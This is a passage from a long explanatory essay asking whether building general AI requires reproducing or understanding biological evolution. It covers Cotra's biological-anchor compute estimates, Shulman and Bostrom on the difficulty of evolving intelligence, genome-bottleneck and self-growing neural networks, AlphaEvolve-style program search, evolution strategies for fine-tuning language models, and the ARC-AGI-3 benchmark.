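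Pope roughly estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000, that still leaves the equivalent of about 120,000 updates for each step of genetic selection. His conclusion that culture moves about 100,000 times faster is only an illustration, because the calculation treats one brain update and one generation of selection as equally informative, and nobody has measured whether they are. He also somewhat overstates how much learning is lost at death in other species, since young songbirds learn from older ones.

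His point about AI holds up better. No company trains millions of small models for a long time, then deletes them all and keeps only a slight change to the code, which would be a terrible use of computers. Researchers have tried milder two-level methods, including one that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

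| | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of learning in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Zador | Training | Training |
| Karpathy | Pretraining | Later training and in-context learning |
| Byrnes | Engineers writing code | Training |
| Pope | None that is useful | Training |

Not all of these comparisons conflict, because each picks out a different similarity. Pretraining is like evolution because it provides a starting point, and like childhood because the model learns particular facts about the world. No experiment will show which resemblance is the real one. Under either description, the comparison matters to the argument about AGI only if training can supply whatever animals got from selection.

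### What does a language model inherit?

A genome passes on rules for building a brain, but each child still has to grow the brain and learn, whereas a copy of a trained language model's weights passes on everything the model learned. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times the capacity of the human genome.

Pope notes that developers train each new model from scratch, so it usually doesn't inherit the old model's weights. Developers do keep the code, which they improve, and the training text, which they add to. The code could be compared to a genome and the text to a culture.

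People learn much of what they can do from their culture. Patel described to Sutton the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how knowledge passes between generations. Nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to find a seal, hunt it and prepare the meat safely. Hunters copy their elders and make small changes, and the method improves over many lifetimes. Sutton agreed, though he called this a small addition to basic trial and error. Patel also mentioned Pope's argument that people seem to have had brains like ours 60,000 years ago but took up farming only about 10,000 years ago, and spent much of the time between building up shared knowledge. A language model gets that knowledge in pretraining.

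Byrnes similarly argues that AI builders never faced a problem that early humans faced in starting culture. Early humans had no reason to share ideas if nobody was listening, and no reason to listen if nobody was sharing any.

Language models depend indirectly on natural selection, because their training text came from people with evolved brains. A defender of the biological argument can therefore fairly say that no language model shows general intelligence arising without natural selection. So language models don't refute the claim that no other process can produce general intelligence.

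Language models depend on past evolution, but that gives nobody a reason to wait until evolution is understood before building artificial general intelligence. Bicycles and tax law also depend on evolution, since evolved people made them. The builders of language models used the products of evolved intelligence without understanding how it evolved or repeating the process, much as a student uses calculus without rediscovering it. Much of what they used came from culture, which weakens the claim that genetic selection should get the credit.

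The borrowing may also be incomplete. People rarely write down what they do without thinking, such as keeping their balance or shifting their gaze. Patel remarked that all mammals learn continually and AI systems don't, whereas AI systems can do mathematics and almost no animal can. One would expect this if models learned from text what culture had recorded but missed what genes supply and no one writes down. If such gaps remained however much text and video the models had, that would be evidence that genes supply something engineers must find by other means, though it wouldn't show that they must find it in biology.

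A stricter test would be a general learner that used no human data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) reached superhuman play at Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. But its programmers gave it the rules, and it could only play Go. An agent of the kind Sutton wants, which learned about the world in general from its own experience, would be direct evidence against the claim that only natural selection can produce a general learner.

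### How much computation did biology use?

A practical answer to Hotz's question about why engineers don't evolve a mind is that it would probably cost too much. Cotra (2020) tried to estimate how much in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which, according to a summary of the report by the research group Epoch AI, means a model that would, once many copies of it were running, change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. A machine able to do most intellectual work would be a strong candidate for TAI, although TAI and AGI are defined differently.

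Cotra used several quantities from biology as starting points, which she called anchors. She measured computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer.

For a human lifetime, she assumed that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and takes a billion seconds (about 32 years) to reach its most productive age:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

She thought this far too low for a machine. GPT-3 had already been trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and DeepMind's AlphaStar had played the video game StarCraft II for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also start with useful assumptions about faces, language and objects. So she raised the figure about a thousandfold. She also discounted amounts that companies could already afford in 2020, which brought her final median to about 10²⁸.

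For evolution, she counted the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, some 10¹⁶ seconds ago. She took a tiny worm as the average ancestor, at 10⁴ FLOP a second, and supposed that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment:

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The genome estimate involves more steps and bears most directly on whether builders need to understand biology. Cotra supposed that engineers could search, as evolution did, among short descriptions that develop into large brains.

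1. The model has as many adjustable numbers, or parameters, as the human genome has bytes: 7.5 × 10⁸.
2. It runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. This is ten times her central figure for the brain.
3. What engineers want from it is an ability such as learning quickly, which shows itself only over a long period. Each trial therefore lasts about five subjective years, or 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds.
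4. Training needs many such trials. One trial per parameter is a convenient approximation, and Cotra uses it herself in a similar calculation for mice.

Multiplying these gives

10¹⁶ × 1.6 × 10⁸ × 7.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10³³ FLOP.

Cotra's full version takes the number of trials from a scaling law and treats the inputs as ranges, but Epoch AI reports nearly the same median, about 10³³.

She doubted that anyone could do this soon. In ordinary networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations every time the network runs. In the genome-sized model, each would have to take part in millions every second, because a gene's effects recur all over a growing brain. To design such a system, she wrote, researchers would have to understand how the genome encodes brain development or find something equally effective without that understanding. Her estimate therefore includes a qualified version of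 the claim that biology must be understood first, which applies only to people who want a model as compact as a genome.

She put most of her confidence in three other estimates. All three assume a model that needs about ten times as much computation to run as a brain does and has the number of parameters typical of a network that size. They differ in how long each trial lasts.

| Anchor | Median, in FLOP | Weight Cotra gave it |
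|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ (10²⁴ before adjustment) | 5% |
| Ordinary network, short trials | 10³² | 15% |
| Ordinary network, medium trials | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Ordinary network, long trials | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

### Ten seconds of evolution

Training runs have stayed near the bottom of this range. Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That ceiling equals a hundred human lifetimes of computation by Cotra's unadjusted figure, or a ten-millionth of her genome estimate. It is also about ten seconds of evolution, using her estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP a second for all the nervous systems on Earth.

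This doesn't show that Cotra was wrong. Her figures were for a transformative model, and no model has yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also assumed 2020 methods. Methods have since improved, so 10²⁶ operations in 2026 may achieve as much as a larger number did in 2020. But for them to match 10³³ operations using 2020 methods, efficiency would have had to increase about fifteenfold every year for six years. Cotra expected it to double every two or three years. If models trained at this scale turn out to be transformative, nearly all her anchors will look much too high.

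The 10²⁶ figure also excludes the computation people's brains did to produce the training text. Typing all of Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, about 11 trillion words, at one word a second would take roughly 350,000 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, the typists' brains would do about 10²⁸ FLOP in that time, a hundred times as much as the training run, even without counting the time they spent learning what to write. Allowing the full 10²⁴ FLOP for each of the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived gives an upper limit of 10³⁵ FLOP for culture as a whole.

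These figures are crude, because some web text is duplicated or written by machines, and nobody knows how much computation a brain does. They still suggest why training a language model can take so much less computation than Cotra's larger anchors. Training is the last stage of a process that had already used far more computation in human brains.

Cotra had a simpler reason to think engineers could need less computation than evolution did. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP, which she estimated was less than evolution used in a second. If engineers needed as much computation as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. But it could beat most human players at StarCraft II. This difference is so large that engineers would still be more efficient than evolution after a considerable correction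 for StarCraft being a narrow skill and for a jellyfish also having to stay alive.

### Would evolution succeed a second time?

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky to produce human intelligence. This possibility leaves a gap in a common argument for AGI, which holds that intelligence can't be terribly hard to produce because evolution did it without foresight, so clever engineers should manage it too.

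They compare two possibilities: intelligence evolves on most planets that have life, or on one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Finding intelligent life on a randomly chosen planet would be overwhelming evidence that it evolves easily, but we didn't choose Earth at random. Everyone who wonders how rare intelligence is lives on a planet where it arose, so the observation that it arose here has a probability of 1 either way. On this reasoning, someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should still think so.

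Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is right. Under the self-indication assumption, your own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. Intelligent observers would be far more common if intelligence evolved easily, so anyone who accepts this assumption should believe that it does. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people object to settling a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. Under the main rival, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist, and you have to look at the details of evolutionary history.

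Shulman and Bostrom use convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar traits, as one piece of evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Observers will always find that their own ancestors became intelligent, however unlikely that was, but they needn't find clever crows, dolphins and octopuses too. If every step towards intelligence took enormous luck, those other lineages should have made almost no progress. Karpathy draws a similar hint from ravens, whose brains are organised very differently from ours.

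This evidence covers only the steps that happened after the lineages separated. Crows, dolphins and humans inherited neurons and a basic vertebrate brain from a shared ancestor, and even the octopus shares neurons with us, so these animals can't show whether neurons themselves were a fluke. No other lineage developed science or written language, so those later steps may also have needed luck. Patel relayed an explanation from the writer Gwern Branwen and from Shulman that requires less luck: birds have a good brain design but couldn't fly with a much heavier brain, while primates had hands, which made extra intelligence more useful. Branwen adds that selection favours learning only for things that change too much for genes to encode but matter enough to be worth learning.

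Shulman and Bostrom conclude that convergent evolution and similar evidence rule out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve.

Even if evolution would usually succeed, rerunning it looks hopeless by brute force. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons alive at any time at about 10²⁵, roughly a tenth of them in insects. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP a second, and fitting a billion years into one means running everything a billion times faster:

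10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP a second.

"How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" estimates that simulating the evolution of nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are, although its simplest neurons would give about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Running at the paper's middle figure of about 10³⁷ for a year would take about 3,000 times as much computation as Cotra's total for evolution, because the paper assumes more neurons and more computation per neuron.

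Engineers could avoid much of this computation, because natural selection wasn't aimed at intelligence. Much of it went into contests between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept occurring. Shulman and Bostrom say the reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know", a range so wide that the estimate is nearly useless as a forecast. Their figures also omit the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. They think simple artificial surroundings might work better than realistic ones, but nobody has shown that for general intelligence.

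If evolution needed luck to produce human intelligence, that matters most to people who would rerun evolution from the beginning. It matters less to someone who trains a model on human writing, because the people who produced that writing were already intelligent.

### Is biology's bill the right one to look at?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, attacked Cotra's whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the resources biology used don't determine what a different method will need. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but few people would predict when AGI will arrive based on when a computer could run on 20 watts. The computation needed depends on the algorithm, and researchers keep finding better ones.

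Yudkowsky also pointed to earlier failures, such as Hans Moravec's forecast of human-level AI, which was based on the computing power of the brain and whose date passed without it arriving. According to *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the dispute, Yudkowsky thought Moravec had gone wrong by ignoring the computation needed for training. He suggested that an anchor for training, if one must be used, should lie somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and a human childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can from its experience. On Cotra's figures, that range runs from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹, which hardly narrows the estimate. Moravec's error made his forecast too early, but Yudkowsky expected Cotra's to be too late because new methods would probably speed up progress.

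If the small training runs of 2026 lead to a transformative model, that will be evidence for Yudkowsky's view on this point, because Cotra allowed for only gradual improvement in algorithms. But she was more cautious than critics of her report sometimes suggest. She spread her estimates over more than ten orders of magnitude and gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation where Cotra worked, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that the evolution figure is useful as an upper bound, because if 10⁴¹ FLOP was enough for natural selection, engineers with as much computation should succeed by some route. Cotra gave a 90% chance that this amount or less would be enough with the methods of 2020.

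Ahuja and Schmidt recalculated the evolution figure in 2023 and lowered it to at most 2 × 10⁴⁰, a small change on this scale. The greater uncertainty is whether this is an upper limit. The figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, and if Earth was one lucky planet among many, a single rerun might produce nothing more intelligent than jellyfish. Anyone who insists that AGI must come from repeated evolution therefore can't say how much computation it would take or whether it would work, but builders who begin with human text don't need to know.

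## Do AI methods modelled on evolution and growth adapt better?

Engineers can copy parts of evolution and growth without reproducing the whole process. They can encode a network's wiring in a small artificial genome, grow a network from a single simulated cell, or breed programs and keep the best. If one of these mechanisms makes animals adaptable, a machine that uses it should handle new tasks better than a conventionally trained one. Several teams have now built such machines.

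### A network that writes another network

Zador suspected in 2019 that the genomic bottleneck is useful because only general rules fit through it. He and three colleagues tested this idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). They used a large network that performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and a small network that acts as its genome. The small network receives the labels of two neurons in the large network, rather than images of digits, and outputs the strength of the connection between those neurons.

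The labels are strings of 0s and 1s, which the team compares to molecular tags on real neurons. In the digit recogniser, each label is ten bits long. For a neuron that receives one pixel of the image, five bits give the pixel's column and five give its row. Running the small network once for every pair of connected neurons produces all the weights of the large one.

The digit recogniser has 784 input neurons (one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image), 800 neurons in the middle and 10 at the output. That makes 636,010 adjustable numbers. One version of the genome has 1,973, which is 322 times fewer.

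Shuvaev and colleagues wanted a genome that was both good and small, so they set out to minimise

J = E₀(G) + λH(G).

G is the genome. E₀(G) is the large network's error after the genome has built it and before any training. H(G) is the amount of information in the genome, which the team approximated by counting the genome's adjustable numbers. λ sets how much accuracy is worth giving up for a smaller genome. In practice, the team chose a genome size and then reduced the error as far as they could.

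Training alternated between the two networks:

1. Train the large network briefly on its task, starting from random weights.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it can.
3. Give the large network the small network's imperfect copy of its weights.
4. Go back to step 1. For the digits and the colour photographs, the team did this 500 times.

Any detail that the small network can't express disappears at step 3. What survives is whatever part of the wiring follows a rule.

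| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct when fully trained without a genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would get 10% in each case. Shuffling the weights of a digit recogniser built from the genome reduced its accuracy to chance, so the genome had encoded which neurons should connect strongly, not just the usual range of strengths. The method also worked on two video games. In BeamRider, a shooting game, the network played well from the first game even at about 3,500-fold compression.

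So a short set of rules can specify a working skill. That supports Zador's account of how a spider might hatch ready to hunt, but having a skill from the start is different from being able to adapt.

### Did the small genome help with anything new?

On the colour photographs, the genome gave the compressed networks a head start in accuracy but did not make them learn faster than ordinary ones. Once an ordinary network had reached a compressed network's starting accuracy, it improved along the same curve as the compressed network had.

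Results on new tasks were mixed. Shuvaev and colleagues used a genome trained on digits to set the initial weights of a network that had to recognise items of clothing. The network learned slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. The team thinks digits are too simple to make a network learn anything general about images.

The genome trained on colour photographs did much better. Networks that started with its weights learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the training images, while networks that started with random weights needed about 20. Copying the trained weights directly worked equally well but took 92 times as many numbers. When the team transferred only the first layer, networks using the genome reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last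 two layers was worse than starting from scratch. Early layers seem to hold features that are useful for many kinds of image, and a small genome preserves those well.

In one test, a simulated cheetah had to move forward as fast as possible. Ordinary networks often learned to tumble on their heads or slide along on their backs, which earned about as much reward as running. Networks built by the genome ran properly. When the team increased gravity by half, every network did badly at first, but the ones built by the genome recovered within several hundred attempts, much sooner than ordinary networks that had learned under normal gravity.

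This is adaptability in the relevant sense, and I know of no better result in favour of the bottleneck. But Shuvaev and colleagues attribute the difference to the odd gaits, which failed under higher gravity and had to be unlearned. An ordinary network might have recovered just as fast if its reward had discouraged sliding, and nobody tested this. The compression was also only 4.9-fold, on a network of 6,092 numbers, so the bottleneck was wide.

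Other limits apply to the whole study. The tasks are small by current standards, and the team didn't try to compete with the best methods. The human genome would need to compress the brain's wiring about 600,000-fold, far more than anything in the table. Engineers already knew that they could delete 90% of a typical network's weights with little loss of performance, so some compressibility is unsurprising.

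The "evolution" also differs greatly from biological evolution. Both the learning and the improvement of the genome use gradient descent, because it is much faster than selecting among random variants. And the genome copies weights that the large network has acquired by training, as if a blacksmith's children inherited his muscles. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, but argue that natural selection can eventually have a similar effect. If animals that learn a skill quickly leave more offspring, the skill may gradually become inborn.

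### Do the rules have to be biological?

An earlier experiment kept closer to what biologists know about how neurons choose partners. Barabási and Beynon (2021), in *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors*, calculated a network's weights from

W = X O Xᵀ.

Each row of X lists how active each gene is in one neuron. O records how strongly each pair of genes promotes a connection. If one neuron has only gene A switched on, another has only gene B, and the entry in O for that pair is 0.7, the connection between them gets a weight of 0.7. Training changes the weights only by changing X and O.

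In a second version, each gene was most active at one place in a layer and faded with distance, as some genes do in an embryo. Three numbers could therefore describe a gene's activity across a whole layer, however many neurons the layer had. Roughly 160 numbers were enough to specify a network with about 620,000 weights that recognised more than 80% of digits. This is 4,000-fold compression, much more than Shuvaev and colleagues achieved on digits.

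Barabási and Beynon also tried a control with no biology in it. It had a small set of adjustable values, each of which shifted all the network's weights at once in a fixed random pattern. On the larger network, it did about as well as the gene-like rules with the same number of values, although the gene-like rules did better on a simpler network with very few values. This suggests that most of the compression was possible because recognising digits is easy. More papers on brain-inspired AI should include such a control.

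A 2019 experiment had already separated the effect of a network's wiring from that of its weights. Adam Gaier and David Ha gave every connection in a network the same weight, tested each wiring pattern with several values of that weight, and bred new patterns from those that did well with all of them. Some of these "weight-agnostic" networks could steer a simulated car or make a simulated two-legged robot walk. With the best single weight, one recognised about 92% of handwritten digits. Wiring alone can evidently produce considerable skill, but ordinary image networks already recognised more than 99% of the same digits.

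### Growing a network from one cell

Hiesinger could object that none of these networks grows. The rules write out the finished wiring in one step. Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023), in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, put growth in. Their network begins as a single cell, and every cell that descends from it runs the same program:

1. Each cell has a state, which is a short list of numbers. Cells pass their states to their neighbours and update their own.
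2. A small network reads the cell's state and decides whether the cell should produce a new one. A new cell connects to its parent and its parent's neighbours.
3. Another small network sets the strength of each connection from the states of the two cells it joins.

After a few cycles of growth, the team tested the result on a task. An evolutionary algorithm tried 512 variants of the program in each generation and shifted the next generation towards those that scored well.

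A program of 162 numbers grew a network of 10 neurons and 33 connections that balanced a pole on a moving cart perfectly in 100 trials. Landing a simulated spacecraft was harder: a program of 868 numbers grew a network of 16 neurons and 78 connections that scored 116 on average, below the 200 that counts as solving the task.

In both cases the genome is several times larger than the network it builds. An engineer who adjusted the 33 connections directly would have less to search through. Najarro and colleagues reply that a longer period of growth would produce networks bigger than the program. It would, but more growth didn't necessarily help. In a version of the spacecraft task that they trained with gradients, the score peaked at 130 after 48 steps of growth and fell to 110 after 128. The gradient version also learned to imitate recordings of the simulated cheetah, but it scored 29, compared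 with 43.1 for a conventional method.

The program also grew the same network whatever happened to it. Najarro and colleagues planned to let activity shape growth, as it does in animals, and without that there was little reason to expect the network to adapt. Later papers have been addressing this. *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (2024) adds spontaneous activity and learning from experience. In *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control* (2024), by Nisioti, Plantec and colleagues, a cell that divides or changes temporarily stops its neighbours from doing the same, which keeps the cells from all becoming alike.

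A growing animal also has to function at every age, which ordinary AI training does not require of a network. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) describes a compact generator that takes the positions of the neurons and the age of the network and produces the wiring for that age. Selection favours generators whose networks perform well throughout development. This might suit a robot whose body changes, though it is harder to see how a chatbot would benefit from developing this way.

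Growth does seem to help with repair. In a neural cellular automaton, every cell of a grid runs the same small trained network, using only information from its immediate neighbourhood. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* describes butterflies that Google researcher Alexander Mordvintsev grew this way. When two collided and one lost a wing, it grew a new one. This robustness is valuable, but regrowing a known shape is different from solving an unfamiliar problem.

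CONGA (Connectome-Generating, AI-Generating Algorithm) applies the same kind of automaton to a real brain. Its developers trained it to reproduce data on where nerve fibres run in the mouse brain, then compared its internal states with gene activity at the same locations. The automaton beat a simple linear model only when they kept it small, which fits Zador's suspicion about the bottleneck. The developers hope that such programs will give engineers a better set of brain-like designs to search through. So far CONGA only predicts wiring and doesn't perform tasks, so it provides no evidence on whether the designs would adapt well.

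### Breeding programs

Selection has had more success in AI as a way of searching for a solution to one hard problem. The best-known system, AlphaEvolve, evolves computer programs. Google DeepMind announced it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as running a loop that "mimics natural selection". The user supplies a simple starting program and a way of scoring results. A language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs found so far, the scorer runs each version, and the next round builds on the best ones.

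The language model takes the place of mutation and produces much more useful changes than natural mutation does. Unlike random mutation, it can propose a different search method or a smarter starting point because it was trained on a great deal of code. Most of its suggestions at least make sense, so the search needs far fewer trials.

By 2026 other researchers were getting new results from similar systems, often cheaply. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports new bounds on how many 1s can fit into a grid of 0s and 1s before a forbidden block of 1s must appear. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for packing circles, for a total of $28.

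The circle-packing system casts doubt on how much of this success is due to evolution. It keeps only its best program and asks a language model once per round to improve it, with no database of competing programs or separate populations. This resembles a programmer revising a draft about as much as it resembles natural selection. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) got better solutions by building a classical optimisation technique into the loop, and notes that other teams have replaced the evolutionary loop with reinforcement learning. If the loop is so easy to simplify or replace, the language model and the scorer probably account for most of the success.

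The system as a whole doesn't become more adaptable, either. AlphaEvolve doesn't change the language model's weights, so nothing it discovers about circles is stored in them for the next problem. It can work on many subjects because ordinary training already gave the language model some information about them.

People still have to decide what evolutionary methods should select for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the objectives and constraints that would steer AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Cattle breeders face a similar difficulty, because selection improves whatever they measure, which is seldom exactly what they want.

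*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small detectors that read a language model's internal activity. Setting up a useful search took a lot of effort, and the probes' programs acquired complicated additions late in the run. The probes improved less on test data than their scores during the search had suggested. The programs had fitted the conditions under which they were selected, which is a small example of the opposite of adaptability.

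### Evolving the weights themselves

Evolution strategies apply selection directly to a network's weights. They are decades old, but researchers long assumed that they couldn't cope with billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that they could, at least for fine-tuning, which means further training of a model that has already been through pretraining. In each round they made 30 copies of a language model, added small random changes to every weight of each copy, and scored the copies' answers. Then they updated the original:

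new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × random change).

The scores in this formula are relative to the group average, so the update moves the weights towards copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below it. Suppose one copy has a particular weight raised by 0.1 and scores +1, while another has it lowered by 0.1 and scores −1. The average of score times change is (1 × 0.1 + (−1) × (−0.1)) / 2 = 0.1, so the weight increases.

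Qiu and colleagues compared this evolution strategy with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on the number puzzle Countdown. In Countdown, a player might have to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, which can be done as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question, then uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. The evolution strategy scored higher on all seven models they tried, often by a wide margin.

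A few months later Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two of the same models and added three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO won seven of the eight contests, mostly narrowly. The Countdown figures show what had changed:

| Model | Team | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
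| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, the evolution strategy did about equally well for both teams, but GRPO did more than twice as well for Abdi and colleagues. They suggest that differences in software, settings or testing may explain this. Much of the evolution strategy's large early lead was therefore due to GRPO's weak results in the other team's tests.

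Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) reported results more favourable to evolution in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. With 300 rounds of training per task, the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four, scoring 74.0% to GRPO's 68.8% in mathematics, for instance. With 100 rounds, it beat GRPO on every task except chemistry, where GRPO did better.

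### Learning without forgetting

Adaptability includes keeping old skills while learning new ones, as animals usually do, and evolution strategies have a serious weakness here. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and repeatedly tested its older ability to choose sensible endings for everyday descriptions. That ability held steady with GRPO, but with the evolution strategy it kept declining after Countdown scores had levelled off, and ended about 10% below its best.

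Hoy and colleagues trained their model on the four tasks in turn. They limited the evolution strategy to 100 rounds per task, because 300 rounds badly damaged what the model had learned earlier. Even so, the evolved model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO-trained model's rose to 78.3%. But the evolved model became a little better at following instructions, while the GRPO-trained model became a little worse. Evolution also raised the chemistry score from 63% to about 69% before chemistry training had begun.

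The forgetting has a plausible mathematical explanation. Random trials give a very noisy estimate of which way the weights should move. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, work out how noisy, on the simplifying assumption that scores change in proportion to the weights. For a table of weights with m rows and n columns and a population of N random directions,

expected squared error ≈ (mn / N) × squared length of the true gradient.

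A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million weights. With 30 directions, the squared error is about 560,000 times the squared length of the gradient, so nearly all of the movement is noise.

Fine-tuning works anyway because changing the weights in most directions hardly affects the task, so the noise does little harm there while the small useful part adds up from round to round. Hoy and colleagues found that the weights drifted much as this account predicts. After four tasks, the evolved model had moved 94 times as far from its starting point as the model trained with GRPO. Drift that is harmless for the current task can still damage what the model learned earlier.

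### Does selection beat ordinary training at scale?

The strongest case for evolution strategies is practical. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds each random change to a table of weights from two short lists of numbers. A 4,096 by 4,096 table then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster for large models with large populations.

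Evolution strategies also need less memory than gradient methods, which have to store each calculation to work backwards through it. On one graphics processor, EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once and GRPO only 64. Given the same hardware and time, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. Sarkar and colleagues tuned a model with 14 billion weights on hardware with too little memory for GRPO, and raised its score on a hard mathematics competition from 13% to 30%. Kaya and Hashemi have since improved the method, with gains of 8 to 14 percentage points on school mathematics for models of 8 and 14 billion weights. Those gains are over EGGROLL, not over gradient training.

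All these models had already learned language through gradient descent, but Sarkar and colleagues pretrained one small language model entirely by evolution, with a population of 1,048,576. It predicted text better than a transformer trained by gradient descent on equally large batches of text (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better). This hints that extra computation might make up for a shortage of data. But evolution took about 180 times as much processor time. The two models also had different designs, and the transformer used a plain form of gradient descent that engineers rarely choose for language models.

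None of this shows that selection beats ordinary training at scale. I expect it to remain useful where gradients are unavailable or memory is short. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an evolution strategy's update in a very large network approaches the gradient if the random changes are small enough. The strategy then uses more computation to estimate what gradient descent calculates directly.

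Building these systems also didn't require an understanding of genetics. An evolution strategy requires random numbers, a score and an average. AlphaEvolve requires a language model and a scoring program. Shuvaev and colleagues borrowed the idea of a small genome, but they state that their method isn't a realistic model of how brains develop. A defender of the biological argument could answer that this is why the results are modest, and that methods closer to real embryos would do better. They might, but the closest so far, networks that grow cell by cell, have managed only the simplest tasks.

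## How adaptable are the systems that scaling has produced?

Ordinary pretraining and reinforcement learning produced OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November 2026, while networks grown cell by cell were learning to balance poles. If computers lack whatever natural selection gave to animals, these models should do badly when they meet something new. But adaptability involves several abilities. An adaptable animal solves problems its ancestors never met, learns from little experience, remembers what it learned, and does all this with a body. Machines are far ahead of animals on some of these abilities and well behind on others.

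### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known test of coping with the unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation made its 135 video games, keeps 110 of them private, and describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo key and a click on a chosen cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or everyday symbols. The only prior knowledge they require is what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, that things fall, and that some things act with a purpose.

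The first level is easy, and a player can learn the basic rules by trial and error. Later levels combine several rules, so someone who passed the first by luck soon gets stuck. To check this, the developers ran a program that pressed keys at random for a million steps, and required that it not beat any level after the first.

A machine's score for a level depends on how quickly it works things out:

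(actions a good human player used ÷ actions the machine used)².

A machine that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game of five levels, perfect play on the first level alone scores about 6.7%.

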